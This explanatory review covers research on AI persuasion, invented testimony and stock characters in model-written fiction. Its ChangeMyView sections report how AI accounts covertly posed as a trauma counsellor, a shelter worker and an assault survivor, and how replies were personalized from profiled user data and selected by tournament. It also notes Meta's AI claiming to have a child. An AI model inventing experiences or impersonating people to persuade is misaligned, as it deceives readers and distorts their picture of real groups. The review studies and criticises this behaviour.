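People's existing knowledge may explain why the two studies differed. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that opinions on it were more settled. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, the system changed attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, while the effect was close to zero among everyone else. This also fits the information account, since people who know less about a subject have more to learn from a story. The researchers had changed their attitude questions between the studies, from two to seven, which may explain part of the difference.

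How close the risk felt seems to have mattered more than how absorbed people were in the story. Compared with the expert's story, the system increased absorption (transportation) only to the extent that it made the risk feel closer, and most of its estimated indirect effect on attitudes came through closeness without involving absorption. These estimates rest on correlations between answers people gave in one sitting, immediately after writing. Nobody has measured whether the change in attitudes lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, but they did not separate storytelling from the other strategies.

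### Finding a message persuasive

Someone can call a message persuasive and keep exactly the same opinion, so a rating of the message does not measure persuasion.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 266 Americans one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. GPT-4o then argued against the participant's view for at least ten minutes. In one group it also had personal details about the participant. A control group read a fixed statement instead and could search the web. Afterwards, participants rated how persuasive the AI's replies had been and stated their opinion again.

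On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after a standard chat and 0.93 after a personalized one, only slightly more than the 0.75 in the control group. These averages ignore direction, so they include people who moved away from the model's position and people who just answered a little differently the second time. The model's position shifted further, by 1.19 points in standard chats and 1.48 in personalized ones. In most chats, the person and the model ended closer together mainly because the model had moved toward the person's position.

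Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the persuasion strategies in each message and any change of position from one turn to the next. Both the participant and the model were most likely to shift in exchanges where the participant, rather than the model, told a personal story. The strategy labels were only moderately reliable, scoring about 73% when a researcher checked them. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a parent who starts to describe losing sight of a child in a crowd may already be having second thoughts about GPS trackers.

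Some of participants' ratings track measured changes in opinion better than others. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the prompts that led more people to agree with "I feel like I learned a lot" also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.90 across the eight prompts. In the As-If Machine experiments, people who found the system enjoyable or realistic also ended up more supportive of the policy, but those who already cared about the subject may have enjoyed writing about it more.

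It is unclear whether a model persuades people better by getting them to tell a story than by telling them one. Participants' attitudes after using the As-If Machine had no detectable relationship with how much of its text they had accepted, so imagining and writing the story themselves, rather than reading the model's sentences, may have changed their minds. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers also had voters tell stories of their own. But Hackenburg and colleagues' results give little support to the idea that this makes a model more persuasive. Their storytelling prompt, which told models to ask for the participant's own experiences, had no advantage over the basic prompt, and deep canvassing, which began by drawing out people's views, was the least persuasive of the eight prompts.

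## Do models invent people and experiences when they argue?

Language models sometimes write invented testimony when they argue. In the best-documented case, AI accounts argued on ChangeMyView for four months while posing as, among others, a trauma counsellor, a shelter worker and a man with in-laws from El Salvador. A prompt prepared for the experiment allowed the models to make such things up, so the case mainly shows what they write with permission. Evidence on what they invent without permission is much more limited.

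### When an invented person counts as evidence

Suppose the Harnby campaign asks a model for an argument, not a story, in favour of the flood-barrier levy. To illustrate what a flood does to a small business, the model could write any of these sentences:

> Imagine a baker on Weir Street who loses both her ovens in the next flood.
>
> Maureen Tuck, a baker on Weir Street, lost both her ovens in 2020.
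>
> I had a bakery on Weir Street, and in 2020 I lost both my ovens.

The word "imagine" labels the baker as hypothetical, so readers know that nobody is reporting a real loss, and they can judge for themselves whether such a thing could happen. If the model made up Maureen Tuck, she is an illustrative person presented as real, and her loss is invented testimony. The narrator's loss in the last sentence is also invented testimony, because the writer claims to have been there and no model has had such an experience.

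A true report is evidence because people are more likely to come across it if the claim it supports is true. Suppose a resident gives even odds that the 2020 flood damaged many of the town's businesses. She thinks she would be four times as likely to hear from a ruined baker if the damage was widespread as if it was not. She can then update her odds:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true / chance if it is false) = 1 × 4 = 4

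Odds of 4 to 1 are a probability of 80%. But a model that invents bakers on request would produce Maureen whether or not the damage was widespread, so the true ratio is 1 and the resident should stay at 50%. If she believes Maureen is real, she wrongly moves to 80%. Three invented shopkeepers, taken for independent witnesses, would move her to more than 98%.

The evidence is false even if the damage really was widespread. The resident would then have a true belief, but an invented baker whose shop stayed dry could have moved her just as far the other way. If she later learns that Maureen doesn't exist, she may also stop believing the true figure of 212 flooded homes and shops.

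### How the ChangeMyView replies were made

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, describe their method in a summary titled *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each suitable new post to one of three conditions. In the generic and personalized conditions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the replies. The models saw only the post in the generic condition. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed mind.

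Each post got 16 draft replies. A model judged them in a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment to keep out harmful or unethical content, but evidently let invented life histories through.

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a prompt planned for the study. It banned "deception and lying about facts and real events", but the models were "allowed to make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". These instructions conflict because a reader takes a past experience to be a real event. The profiling prompt falsely stated that the Reddit users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

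| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The human figure covers only direct replies to a post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view. That makes it a fairer baseline than one that includes comments further down the thread. However, the researchers analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they replied to, because they dropped posts that users later deleted. They do not say whether they trimmed the human baseline in the same way. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for all 1,783 comments from the AI accounts, or 7.7%, which is still nearly three times the human rate. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* adds that the study had no controls for other bots, so the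 AI accounts may sometimes have been persuading other bots.

Willison raises a more basic problem, which is that an honest person can draw only on experiences they have had, while these models could invent whatever biography suited the post. People who were free to lie might have been just as persuasive. To find out, researchers would need to compare models and people, each with and without permission to invent. They could do this with volunteers who know that some of what they read may be made up.

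### Who the accounts claimed to be

Willison quotes a comment about immigration whose writer says he is a centrist with a Hispanic wife. He says her relatives have never voted Republican, but nearly all of them favour tight immigration control. The family history lends him credibility when he describes what immigrants think, but it is inconsistent. He says his wife's parents both immigrated from El Salvador, then a few lines later says her mother was born in the United States. A human liar might make the same slip, and a reader in the middle of a debate could easily miss it.

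404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives more examples. One account criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". Another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen "firsthand" how setting men against women hurts vulnerable people. A third described being the victim of statutory rape at 15.

Testimony like this also misinforms readers about the group the speaker claims to belong to. Someone who reads the comment about Black Lives Matter gets a false data point about what Black men believe. A commenter under Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asked whether an AI's "single Black parent" reflects actual single Black parents or a remix of stereotypes, which readers cannot tell from the AI's comment alone.

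### Disclosure and reaction

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users, who numbered 3.8 million according to Ho (2025) in the Washington Post. CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, say they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. They also complain that the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" approved by the university's ethics commission to personalized ones without consulting the commission again.

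The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. In a Reddit comment quoted in a press article archived by the AI Incident Database, they also argued that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". This was a defense of the positions the accounts took, but the moderators also objected to the false evidence. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had deceptively impersonated people, with statements such as "I am a sexual assault survivor" that were "manifestly untrue".

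The University of Zurich gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Its ethics committee had earlier called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules and inform participants as far as possible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university later said that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible.

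Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish.

### Identities and experience in 1,532 comments

Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts.

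| What the comment contains | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| An identity that the writer adopts | 42.9% |
| A reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| Authority from personal experience | 64.7% |
| Authority from outside sources, such as laws or studies | 74.8% |
| Authority from formal credentials | 3.9% |
| A vivid case used as evidence of how common something is | 43.8% |

These figures imply that at least 39% of the comments drew on both personal experience and outside sources. At least 22% claimed experience without adopting an identity, since a writer can describe seeing something without saying who they are. Formal credentials were rare. In one typical comment, the writer claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who could explain social issues better than most political analysts.

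Because a model, unlike a human writer, has no workplace or childhood to report, a label for personal experience is nearly enough to show that the experience was invented. If the labels are right, well over half the comments contained invented testimony. Some of it was mild, though, since claiming a nationality counts as adopting an identity, just as claiming to be a trauma survivor does. The labels also have no separate category for third parties like Maureen Tuck, and they do not show whether the outside sources existed or supported the claims.

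Jaidka and Ahmed reviewed 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors. For the authority labels, they relied on a check from an earlier study of similar texts instead of testing them on this archive. The 64.7% figure for authority is therefore less certain than the 42.9% figure for identity.

They also conclude that the AI accounts reversed the human pattern, in which people on the forum rely more on experience than on outside sources. One basis for this is a small sample in Churina and Jaidka's *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024). Of 89 labels for what appear to be human comments, 67 marked no claim to authority, 19 marked experience and two marked outside sources.

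| | Human sample | AI accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 21% | 64.7% |
| Outside sources | 2% | 74.8% |

The AI accounts claimed experience about three times as often as people did. They also cited outside sources, which the people in the sample almost never did. People who claimed any authority usually based it on experience, so experience made up a larger share of their appeals than of the AI accounts' appeals.

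The figures for humans are shaky because Churina and Jaidka give conflicting counts for the same models in different tables, and their printed instructions to annotators include no category for experience. In the other source for the comparison, *Auditing Counterfire* (2024), Verma, Jaidka and Churina found equal counts of phrases appealing to experience, outside sources and forum rules in human comments. Those are counts of matched phrases, not shares of comments, so they can't be compared with the 64.7%. Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison with human replies from the same threads a priority for future work.

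### Instructions, models and selection

The archive does not record which model or condition produced each comment, so the 64.7% could have several causes. The prompt permitted invented experiences, and the models may differ in how often they invent them. Fine-tuning could also contribute, because a model trained on comments that earned deltas can learn to write "when I was in the army" without learning that the sentence has to be true. Many of the people who wrote those comments presumably had served in the army or worked as nurses.

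The tournament could have had a very large effect. Suppose each draft has probability p of including an invented experience, the 16 drafts are independent, and the judge always prefers a draft that includes one. The winner then includes an invented experience with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^16

If p is 10%, the result is 81%. A p of only about 6% is enough to produce the observed 64.7%. If personal experience has no effect on the judge's choice, p has to be 64.7%. So the published comments are compatible with models that rarely invent experiences and a judge that strongly favors them, or with models that invent them in most drafts. The 15 rejected drafts for each post would show which is right, but the archive contains only the published comments.

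A campaign that generates many drafts and keeps the one with the best predicted response could end up using a false witness that nobody asked for, if the scoring favours such drafts.

### Arguing without permission to invent

Two studies had models answer ChangeMyView posts without inviting them to adopt a persona. In one, Verma and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a post and some evidence and asked for a counter-argument in one of three styles. They then searched the replies for set phrases that signal an appeal to experience. They found none in the plain style or in a style whose prompt asked for "personal or statistical evidence". The count was six for a style built around questions to the reader, compared with ten for human comments. However, the phrases came from discussions among Wikipedia editors, and such a list could easily miss a claim of experience like "I had a bakery on Weir Street".

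Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, appended a short request to each post, starting "You have one chance to change my view." Nearly all the replies from three older models expressed trust in the poster, often by saying "I understand your perspective." Human comments that earned a delta rarely expressed such trust. A model that claims to understand someone uses the language of a human relationship but doesn't invent an event. The study measured social signals like this one, so it doesn't show how often models invent people.

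These results suggest that older models given a plain prompt expressed sympathy more readily than they claimed personal experiences. Fine-tuning may change that. In one of Churina and Jaidka's tables, 16 of 40 labels for GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Reddit comments were for experience, while the version fine-tuned on Twitter replies had none. This is weak evidence at best, because their tables conflict.

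Invented experience has also appeared in an ordinary product. Willison recalls that Meta's AI, posting in Facebook groups, wrote "I have a child who is also 2e" (gifted and disabled) and said the child had attended a New York City programme for gifted pupils. Meta had labelled the reply as coming from its AI, so a reader who stopped to think would know there was no child. A parent choosing a school might still give some weight to what sounds like another parent's experience.

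None of these studies covers journalism, where articles are expected to name and quote people. If someone asks a model for a newspaper feature on the Harnby flood and supplies no interviews, the model can leave the quotations out, mark where they should go or make them up. An invented quotation is worst when it is attributed to a real person, because it misrepresents them and they may have to deny it. If a model also reuses the same few names and occupations, the same invented witness may appear in several articles.

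### Rules for persuasive writing

According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's usage policies of January 2025 restricted generating disinformation and false online engagement, and required disclosure when people were interacting with an automated system. Covert accounts with false biographies appear to conflict with both rules. The European Union's AI Act prohibits purposefully manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and impair informed decisions. A story about one invented baker would probably not meet those conditions.

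Disclosure rules do little about false evidence in persuasive essays. If a Harnby campaigner asks a model for an essay and publishes it under her own name, its readers aren't interacting with an automated system, but Maureen Tuck is still false evidence. Whether she counts as disinformation depends on how broadly one defines the word. The Meta reply also shows that a model can disclose that it is an AI and claim to have a child in the same post.

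A persuasive essay is openly one-sided, so a model doesn't deceive readers by arguing for the view it was asked to defend or by leaving out the best objections. But readers don't expect the writer to invent people, quotations or experiences and present them as real. A workable rule for essays could therefore forbid such inventions while letting the model give only the reasons that support its side.

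A stricter rule against all invented people would go too far. Philosophers and teachers rely on hypothetical cases, and fiction is a legitimate way to make a point. A leaflet can use an invented baker to show how a flood ruins a business without publicizing a real victim's losses. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article went further and argued that only the words matter, since everyone on Reddit uses a pseudonym anyway. But readers still assume that somebody had the experience described, even if a pseudonym hides who it was. Another commenter wrote that they were willing to change their mind online only if they sensed they were talking to a person, and that widespread AI comments would make them impossible to persuade.

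The defence of hypotheticals and fiction depends on readers being able to recognise them. If Green and Brock's results for fiction labels carry over, an honest persuader should lose little persuasive effect by labelling a case as invented. The label would only partly protect readers, since some will be swayed by a case they know is invented, but it would give them the information they need to discount it, which Maureen's readers never get. The label works best where readers can't miss it, and an argument can put a real figure beside the invented case: "Imagine a baker on Weir Street who loses both her ovens. The 2020 flood entered 212 homes and shops."

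## Which characters and settings do models fall back on, and why?

When a prompt doesn't say whom a story should be about, language models often return to the same few people and places. A stock character is a name, occupation or type that a model reuses across unrelated stories. The best known is Elias, often a lighthouse keeper. Bakers like the one on Weir Street also recur.

### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

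For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They sent each model five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", 1,000 times each. Another model picked out the first names, settings and occupations, and a statistical procedure separated the 11 most common words from the rest. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories.

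| Word | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% |
| keeper | 48.1% |
| Elias | 26.5% |
| Mara | 16.7% |
| Elara | 13.1% |
| clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor, conductor | 1.9% to 6.6% each |

The 88.3% includes any story with one baker in it, even if the rest of the story is original. But a longer list of 61 words covers 98% of the stories, and nearly half the stories combine a name, an occupation and a setting.

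The words "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse" appear "in some combination" in 66.6% of the stories. That figure must include stories with only one of the words, because their individual shares add up to 125.8%, so at most 62.9% of stories could contain two or more. Gizmodo reported this as Elias the lighthouse keeper appearing in two-thirds of the stories, which is impossible if only 26.5% mention an Elias.

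All the models write about lighthouses, but each of the three names appears mainly in one model's stories. The next table shows how often these words occur per million words of story.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

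Claude rarely used any of the three names, but it gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so someone who reads only one model's stories may notice more repetition than they would expect from the averages.

Some of these characters have spread beyond chatbots. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, stories about Elias Thorne are flooding self-published books, YouTube and fake news sites. The software engineer Daniel May found that people began searching Google for the name only in late 2025.

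### Searching the training data

Models might use these words often because human writers do. To check, Hamilton and Mimno counted the words in about 2,700 contemporary novels and in 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit. They also searched the training data that the Allen Institute has made public for OLMo 3. The figures are again per million words.

| Text | Elias | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
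| The models' stories | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Published novels, 2007 to 2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Amateur stories on Reddit | 1.3 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

The name Elias is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in novels. The names are more common in the post-training stories than in any other human or training text, but still far rarer than in the models' own stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories (3.9%) contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, but these later stages contain far fewer stories.

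Hamilton and Mimno traced the words to 3,053 stories, a small part of one model's training data, but did not show that those stories cause the repetition. Testing that would require removing the stories, repeating the training and counting how often lighthouses still appear. The same search is impossible for the other three companies' models because their training data is not public.

Two details make the small share harder to interpret. First, the researchers counted only the preferred answers in the preference data. Preference training makes a feature more likely if it is more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, so a model trained on data with a share of 8.0% could be pushed strongly towards lighthouses or not at all. Second, the post-training stories answer all kinds of requests, and a story written as cartoon fan fiction is unlikely to include Elias. It would be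 fairer to compare the output with training stories that answer requests as open as "Write a story", where the share might be much higher.

### What models may be avoiding

Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and others contain crude humour or adult content. OLMo 3 does not usually write such material. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave quiet tales about keepers and clockmakers as the safest option. They leave this idea for others to test.

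Avoidance alone would probably not be enough. If four in five of the post-training stories were unsuitable, none of those contained the 11 words, and training suppressed every unsuitable story, the words would appear in 3,053 of the remaining 15,792 stories, or about 19%. This is far below 88.3%, so either the open requests in the training data already had many more lighthouses or something else amplified them.

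Developers have a motive to keep models away from other people's characters. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) warns of legal risk when a model generates content about protected characters and someone makes money from it. Its example is *Fifty Shades of Grey*, which began as *Twilight* fan fiction and whose author changed the characters' names before publication. This motive doesn't show that any developer trained a model to change names in the same way.

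### Characters from books and films

Reusing Harry Potter is different from reusing Elias, because Harry Potter comes from a particular book and most readers would recognize him. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of reuse by giving models the opening of a story based on an event in one of 118 copyrighted novels and asking for an original story. A story counted as copying if it named more than three of the novel's characters, not counting any in the prompt.

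| Model | After pre-training only | After the developer's post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.6% | 4.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.9% | 2.9% |

The decline is consistent with post-training steering models away from copyrighted characters. But it could also occur because a model trained only to predict text may continue the novel it recognizes, while a post-trained model is more likely to follow the instruction to be original. Chen and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear because the developers keep their training data secret. When another team post-trained Llama 2 70B on public data, the rate fell only to 4.6%, or to 3.4% after training on preferences as well.

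GPT-4-Turbo copied characters in 4.5% of cases. This rate does not measure how often published characters appear when the prompt does not start from a novel's plot.

Nobody appears to have measured how often models put famous fictional AIs, such as HAL or Skynet, into their stories. The closest study, *Experimental Narratives* (Beguš, 2023), compared 250 stories by American crowdworkers with 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. All continued a prompt in which a human creates an artificial human and someone falls in love with it. Some of the crowdworkers borrowed names from films, including Hal, Samantha from *Her* and Ava from *Ex Machina*, but both people and models generally used names with no obvious source, such as Martin and Jessica.

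Beguš tested the models on excerpts with a character's name removed and concluded that they had memorized every film and series script she tried. A count of names would still be hard to interpret. Ava, for example, is a robot in *Ex Machina* but also an ordinary girl's name, so researchers would have to check whether the character resembles the one in the film. GPT-4 often called its female inventors Amelia, which Beguš thinks may come from the aviator Amelia Earhart, though it looks more like a stock name than a borrowed character.

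### A preference for familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for the sameness. They argue that the people who rate models' answers favour familiar text, and that training on the ratings amplifies this "typicality bias". The resulting loss of variety is usually called mode collapse.

They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated as equally correct, and modelled the helpfulness rating as

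rating = real usefulness + α × log(probability of the answer) + noise

where the probability comes from a model that has only been pre-trained. If raters did not care about familiarity, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different models, both clearly positive. The answers came from a general dataset of ratings, so this does not show how people choose between stories. More probable answers may also be clearer, in which case the raters were partly rewarding good writing.

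Preference training balances the rating against a penalty, β, for moving away from the starting model. For answers that are equally useful, *Verbalized Sampling* derives the result

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose that three equally good stories start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that γ is 3. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which sum to 0.16, so the new probabilities are 78%, 17% and 5%. The raters needed only a slight preference for the familiar to cause this kind of shift, because the preference breaks ties between equally good answers, and "Write a story" has a great many of those.

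This explains why a model's stories become more alike, but not why they converge on lighthouses. Elias and Elara are rare in human writing, so a bias towards familiar text should have favoured more ordinary names. Both accounts could be right if the example answers made Elias slightly more likely than other names before preference training began. With γ at 3, a name that starts three times as likely as the next most likely name ends up 27 times as likely. No study has tested this combined explanation.

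*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example answers can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of the target text, and that some models are too varied to begin with. It also cites earlier research which found that training on preferences reduces diversity. The overuse of Elias is therefore more likely to come from preference training, though it could begin earlier.

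### Characters who learn something

A story with an unusual name in it can still follow a familiar pattern. In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared the protagonists of 4,400 stories by eight models with those of 200 stories people had posted on Reddit. To keep the subjects similar, they had a model turn each human story into a writing prompt for the eight models. A language model then classified each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites from literary theory.

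The models' protagonists were more likely than the human writers' to be stylized (idealized or exaggerated), to change during the story, and to stand for an abstract idea. Most of the models' stories settled the protagonist's fate, while most of the human ones left it open. Both groups nearly always wrote coherent protagonists whose thoughts were clear to the reader.

Larger models wrote almost the same mix of protagonists as smaller ones, with slightly fewer stylized characters. However, the largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, and none was a leading model of 2026. The classifications are also imperfect, since the experts who labelled a test set agreed only moderately (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

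Beguš also found stock characters. GPT's inventors were all brilliant, hard-working and obsessed, whatever their gender. Their creations were equally intelligent, but the stories described artificial women as beautiful 19 times and artificial men only three times. Only the stories written by people had loneliness and grief as themes.

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) argue that models write kitsch, which appeals to emotions nearly everyone shares and presents them in a conventional way. They took ten prize-winning short stories from a competition and had GPT-4o extract the premise of each, then write a new story from the premise alone. In one of the human stories, Tom drinks on a park bench with nobody left to go home to. In GPT-4o's version, Sam clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion and finally resolves to honour her memory by changing.

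In the main study, 101 people first chose the definition of kitsch closest to their own, then read pairs of stories without knowing who had written them.

| Chosen definition of kitsch | Ratings that called the model's story kitschier |
|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 70.6% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 42.2% |
| Bad art | 31.8% |

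The first two definitions match those in academic writing on kitsch. Readers who chose either of them usually found the model's story kitschier, but 67% of all preference ratings favoured the model's version. Klinge and colleagues attribute the sentimentality to training, because text prediction favours common phrases and themes, and preference training favours what people like. They argue for this explanation but did not test it, and their stories come from one model released in 2024.

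### Counting repeated names

Names are the easiest part of this sameness to measure, because a program can count them. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Nearly every prompt included five pictograms, as images or as a list of words, that the story had to use in order. The researchers then measured repetition with what they call the Slop Ratio:

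Slop Ratio = sum of c(c − 1) for every name / N(N − 1)

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of named characters. Suppose ten characters include four called Elias, two called Mara and four whose names appear once each. The calculation is

(4 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / (10 × 9) = 14/90 ≈ 0.16

The ratio is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name. With ordinary prompts, it averaged 0.073 across the 19 models that regularly named their characters.

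How often names repeated differed by language, but Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Leo is also popular with French parents, but 16.6% of characters in the French stories had the name, compared with 0.7% of babies in the national records. Extra reasoning before writing did not make the names more varied.

### What happens after a ban

Banning overused names can fail because the model may start overusing others. Suppose a model no longer uses Elias and Mara, but its next ten characters include four called Hemlock and two called Rowan. The Slop Ratio is still 0.16, even though none of the ten has a banned name.

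Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore split the ratio into a known part, from names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters under ordinary prompts, and an emergent part, from all other names. When they banned each model's 20 most common names, the known part fell from 0.070 to 0.002, while the emergent part rose from about 0.003 to 0.014. Under the ban, for example, Google's Gemma used the name Hemlock 44 times. The researchers call this the balloon effect because suppressing some repeated names makes others repeat more, as squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

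They conclude that such bans do not remove repetition. Their figures suggest a milder conclusion, because the total fell by more than three-quarters, from 0.073 to 0.016. The ban did backfire in one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters until it received the list and then called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

Bans also made names less natural. With ordinary prompts, 52% of names in the English stories appeared in American birth records, but only 20% did after the ban. In German, the share of real names fell from 43% to 9%. Simply telling models to avoid clichéd names did not help, and the Slop Ratio rose slightly, though possibly by chance.

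### Speculative naming

Mozo Quesada and colleagues propose speculative naming, a method that separates choosing names from writing the story and tracks the names already used. The Harnby campaign, for example, could use it to name the characters in a story about the cobbler and a neighbour.

1. The model writes the whole story with placeholders instead of names.
2. In a second call, the model proposes five sets of names and gives a probability for each.
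3. A program scores each name by its share of the model's characters, either under ordinary prompts or in the current batch, whichever is larger. The score of a set is the sum of its names' scores.
4. The program weights each set by its stated probability × e^(−λ × score), where λ is the strength of the penalty for repetition.
5. It picks a set at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
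6. It puts the names into the story.
7. It adds them to the running count, so that later stories are less likely to use them.

Three made-up sets are enough to show the effect with λ at 10.

| Cobbler and neighbour | Model's probability | Score | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias and Mara | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.083 | 18% |
| Martin and Jess | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.246 | 55% |
| Leo and Ruth | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.121 | 27% |

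Elias and Mara were the model's first choice but now have less than a one in five chance of being chosen. A strict version of the method rejects any set that includes a name with a share of 2% or more and takes the most probable set that remains. If Leo accounts for all of the 0.05 in the last row, and Martin and Jess have 0.01 each, this version would choose Martin and Jess.

| Method | Slop Ratio | Real names in the English stories |
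|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.073 | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 most common names | 0.016 | 20% |
| Second model reviews the names and asks for changes | 0.010 | 38% |
| Speculative naming, no penalty | 0.008 | 43% |
| Speculative naming, λ = 10 | 0.005 | 44% |
| Speculative naming, strict | 0.004 | 44% |

The strict version cut repetition by 95%, but the method cut it by 89% without a penalty, so most of the gain came from writing the story with placeholders first and then asking for several sets of names. Placeholders alone were not enough, because Elara was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models when they filled in the placeholders without proposing alternatives.

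Zhang and colleagues proposed asking for several answers with probabilities as a remedy for mode collapse in general, and in their tests it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for all possible answers. The stated probabilities may therefore matter less than having a list to choose from.

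The penalty does help with names that keep recurring. Without it, Elara remained the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9% to 12% of characters. With it, Kaelen soon replaced Elara as the most common name, at 4% to 6%.

Part of the strict version's lead depends on what counts as the same name. The main analysis treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names, and about 40% of the names from speculative naming had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% under ordinary prompts. On first names alone, the strict version's ratio was 0.0100 and the reviewing model's was 0.0108, almost a tie. Speculative naming also uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary prompt.

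Without the five pictograms, the models' stories became more alike, regardless of the characters' names. A campaign could therefore give the lighthouse keeper a different name in each of 20 stories and still repeat the same plot.

### What a stock character might cost a persuader

Familiar characters may matter little to someone who reads a single story. A resident of Harnby who has never read about Elias before has no reason to mind him, and Klinge and colleagues' readers mostly enjoyed the conventional versions more. Familiar characters might even make a story more believable, since Chu and Liu suggest that fluency and coherence make a model's stories believable.

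A reader who recognizes a character's name as one that models often use may guess that a model wrote the story. That guess could weaken the story's effect on beliefs if it works like an AI label, which weakened the effect in Chu and Liu's experiments. Frequent chatbot users are the most likely to notice the name, so the loss of persuasive effect may grow as more people read models' stories.

Repetition is a bigger problem for a campaign that publishes many stories. Twenty stories with one named character apiece give 190 pairs of characters. At the average Slop Ratio of 0.073, about 14 of those pairs would share a name, roughly as many as if six of the 20 characters were called Elias. At a ratio of 0.004, the expected number is less than one.

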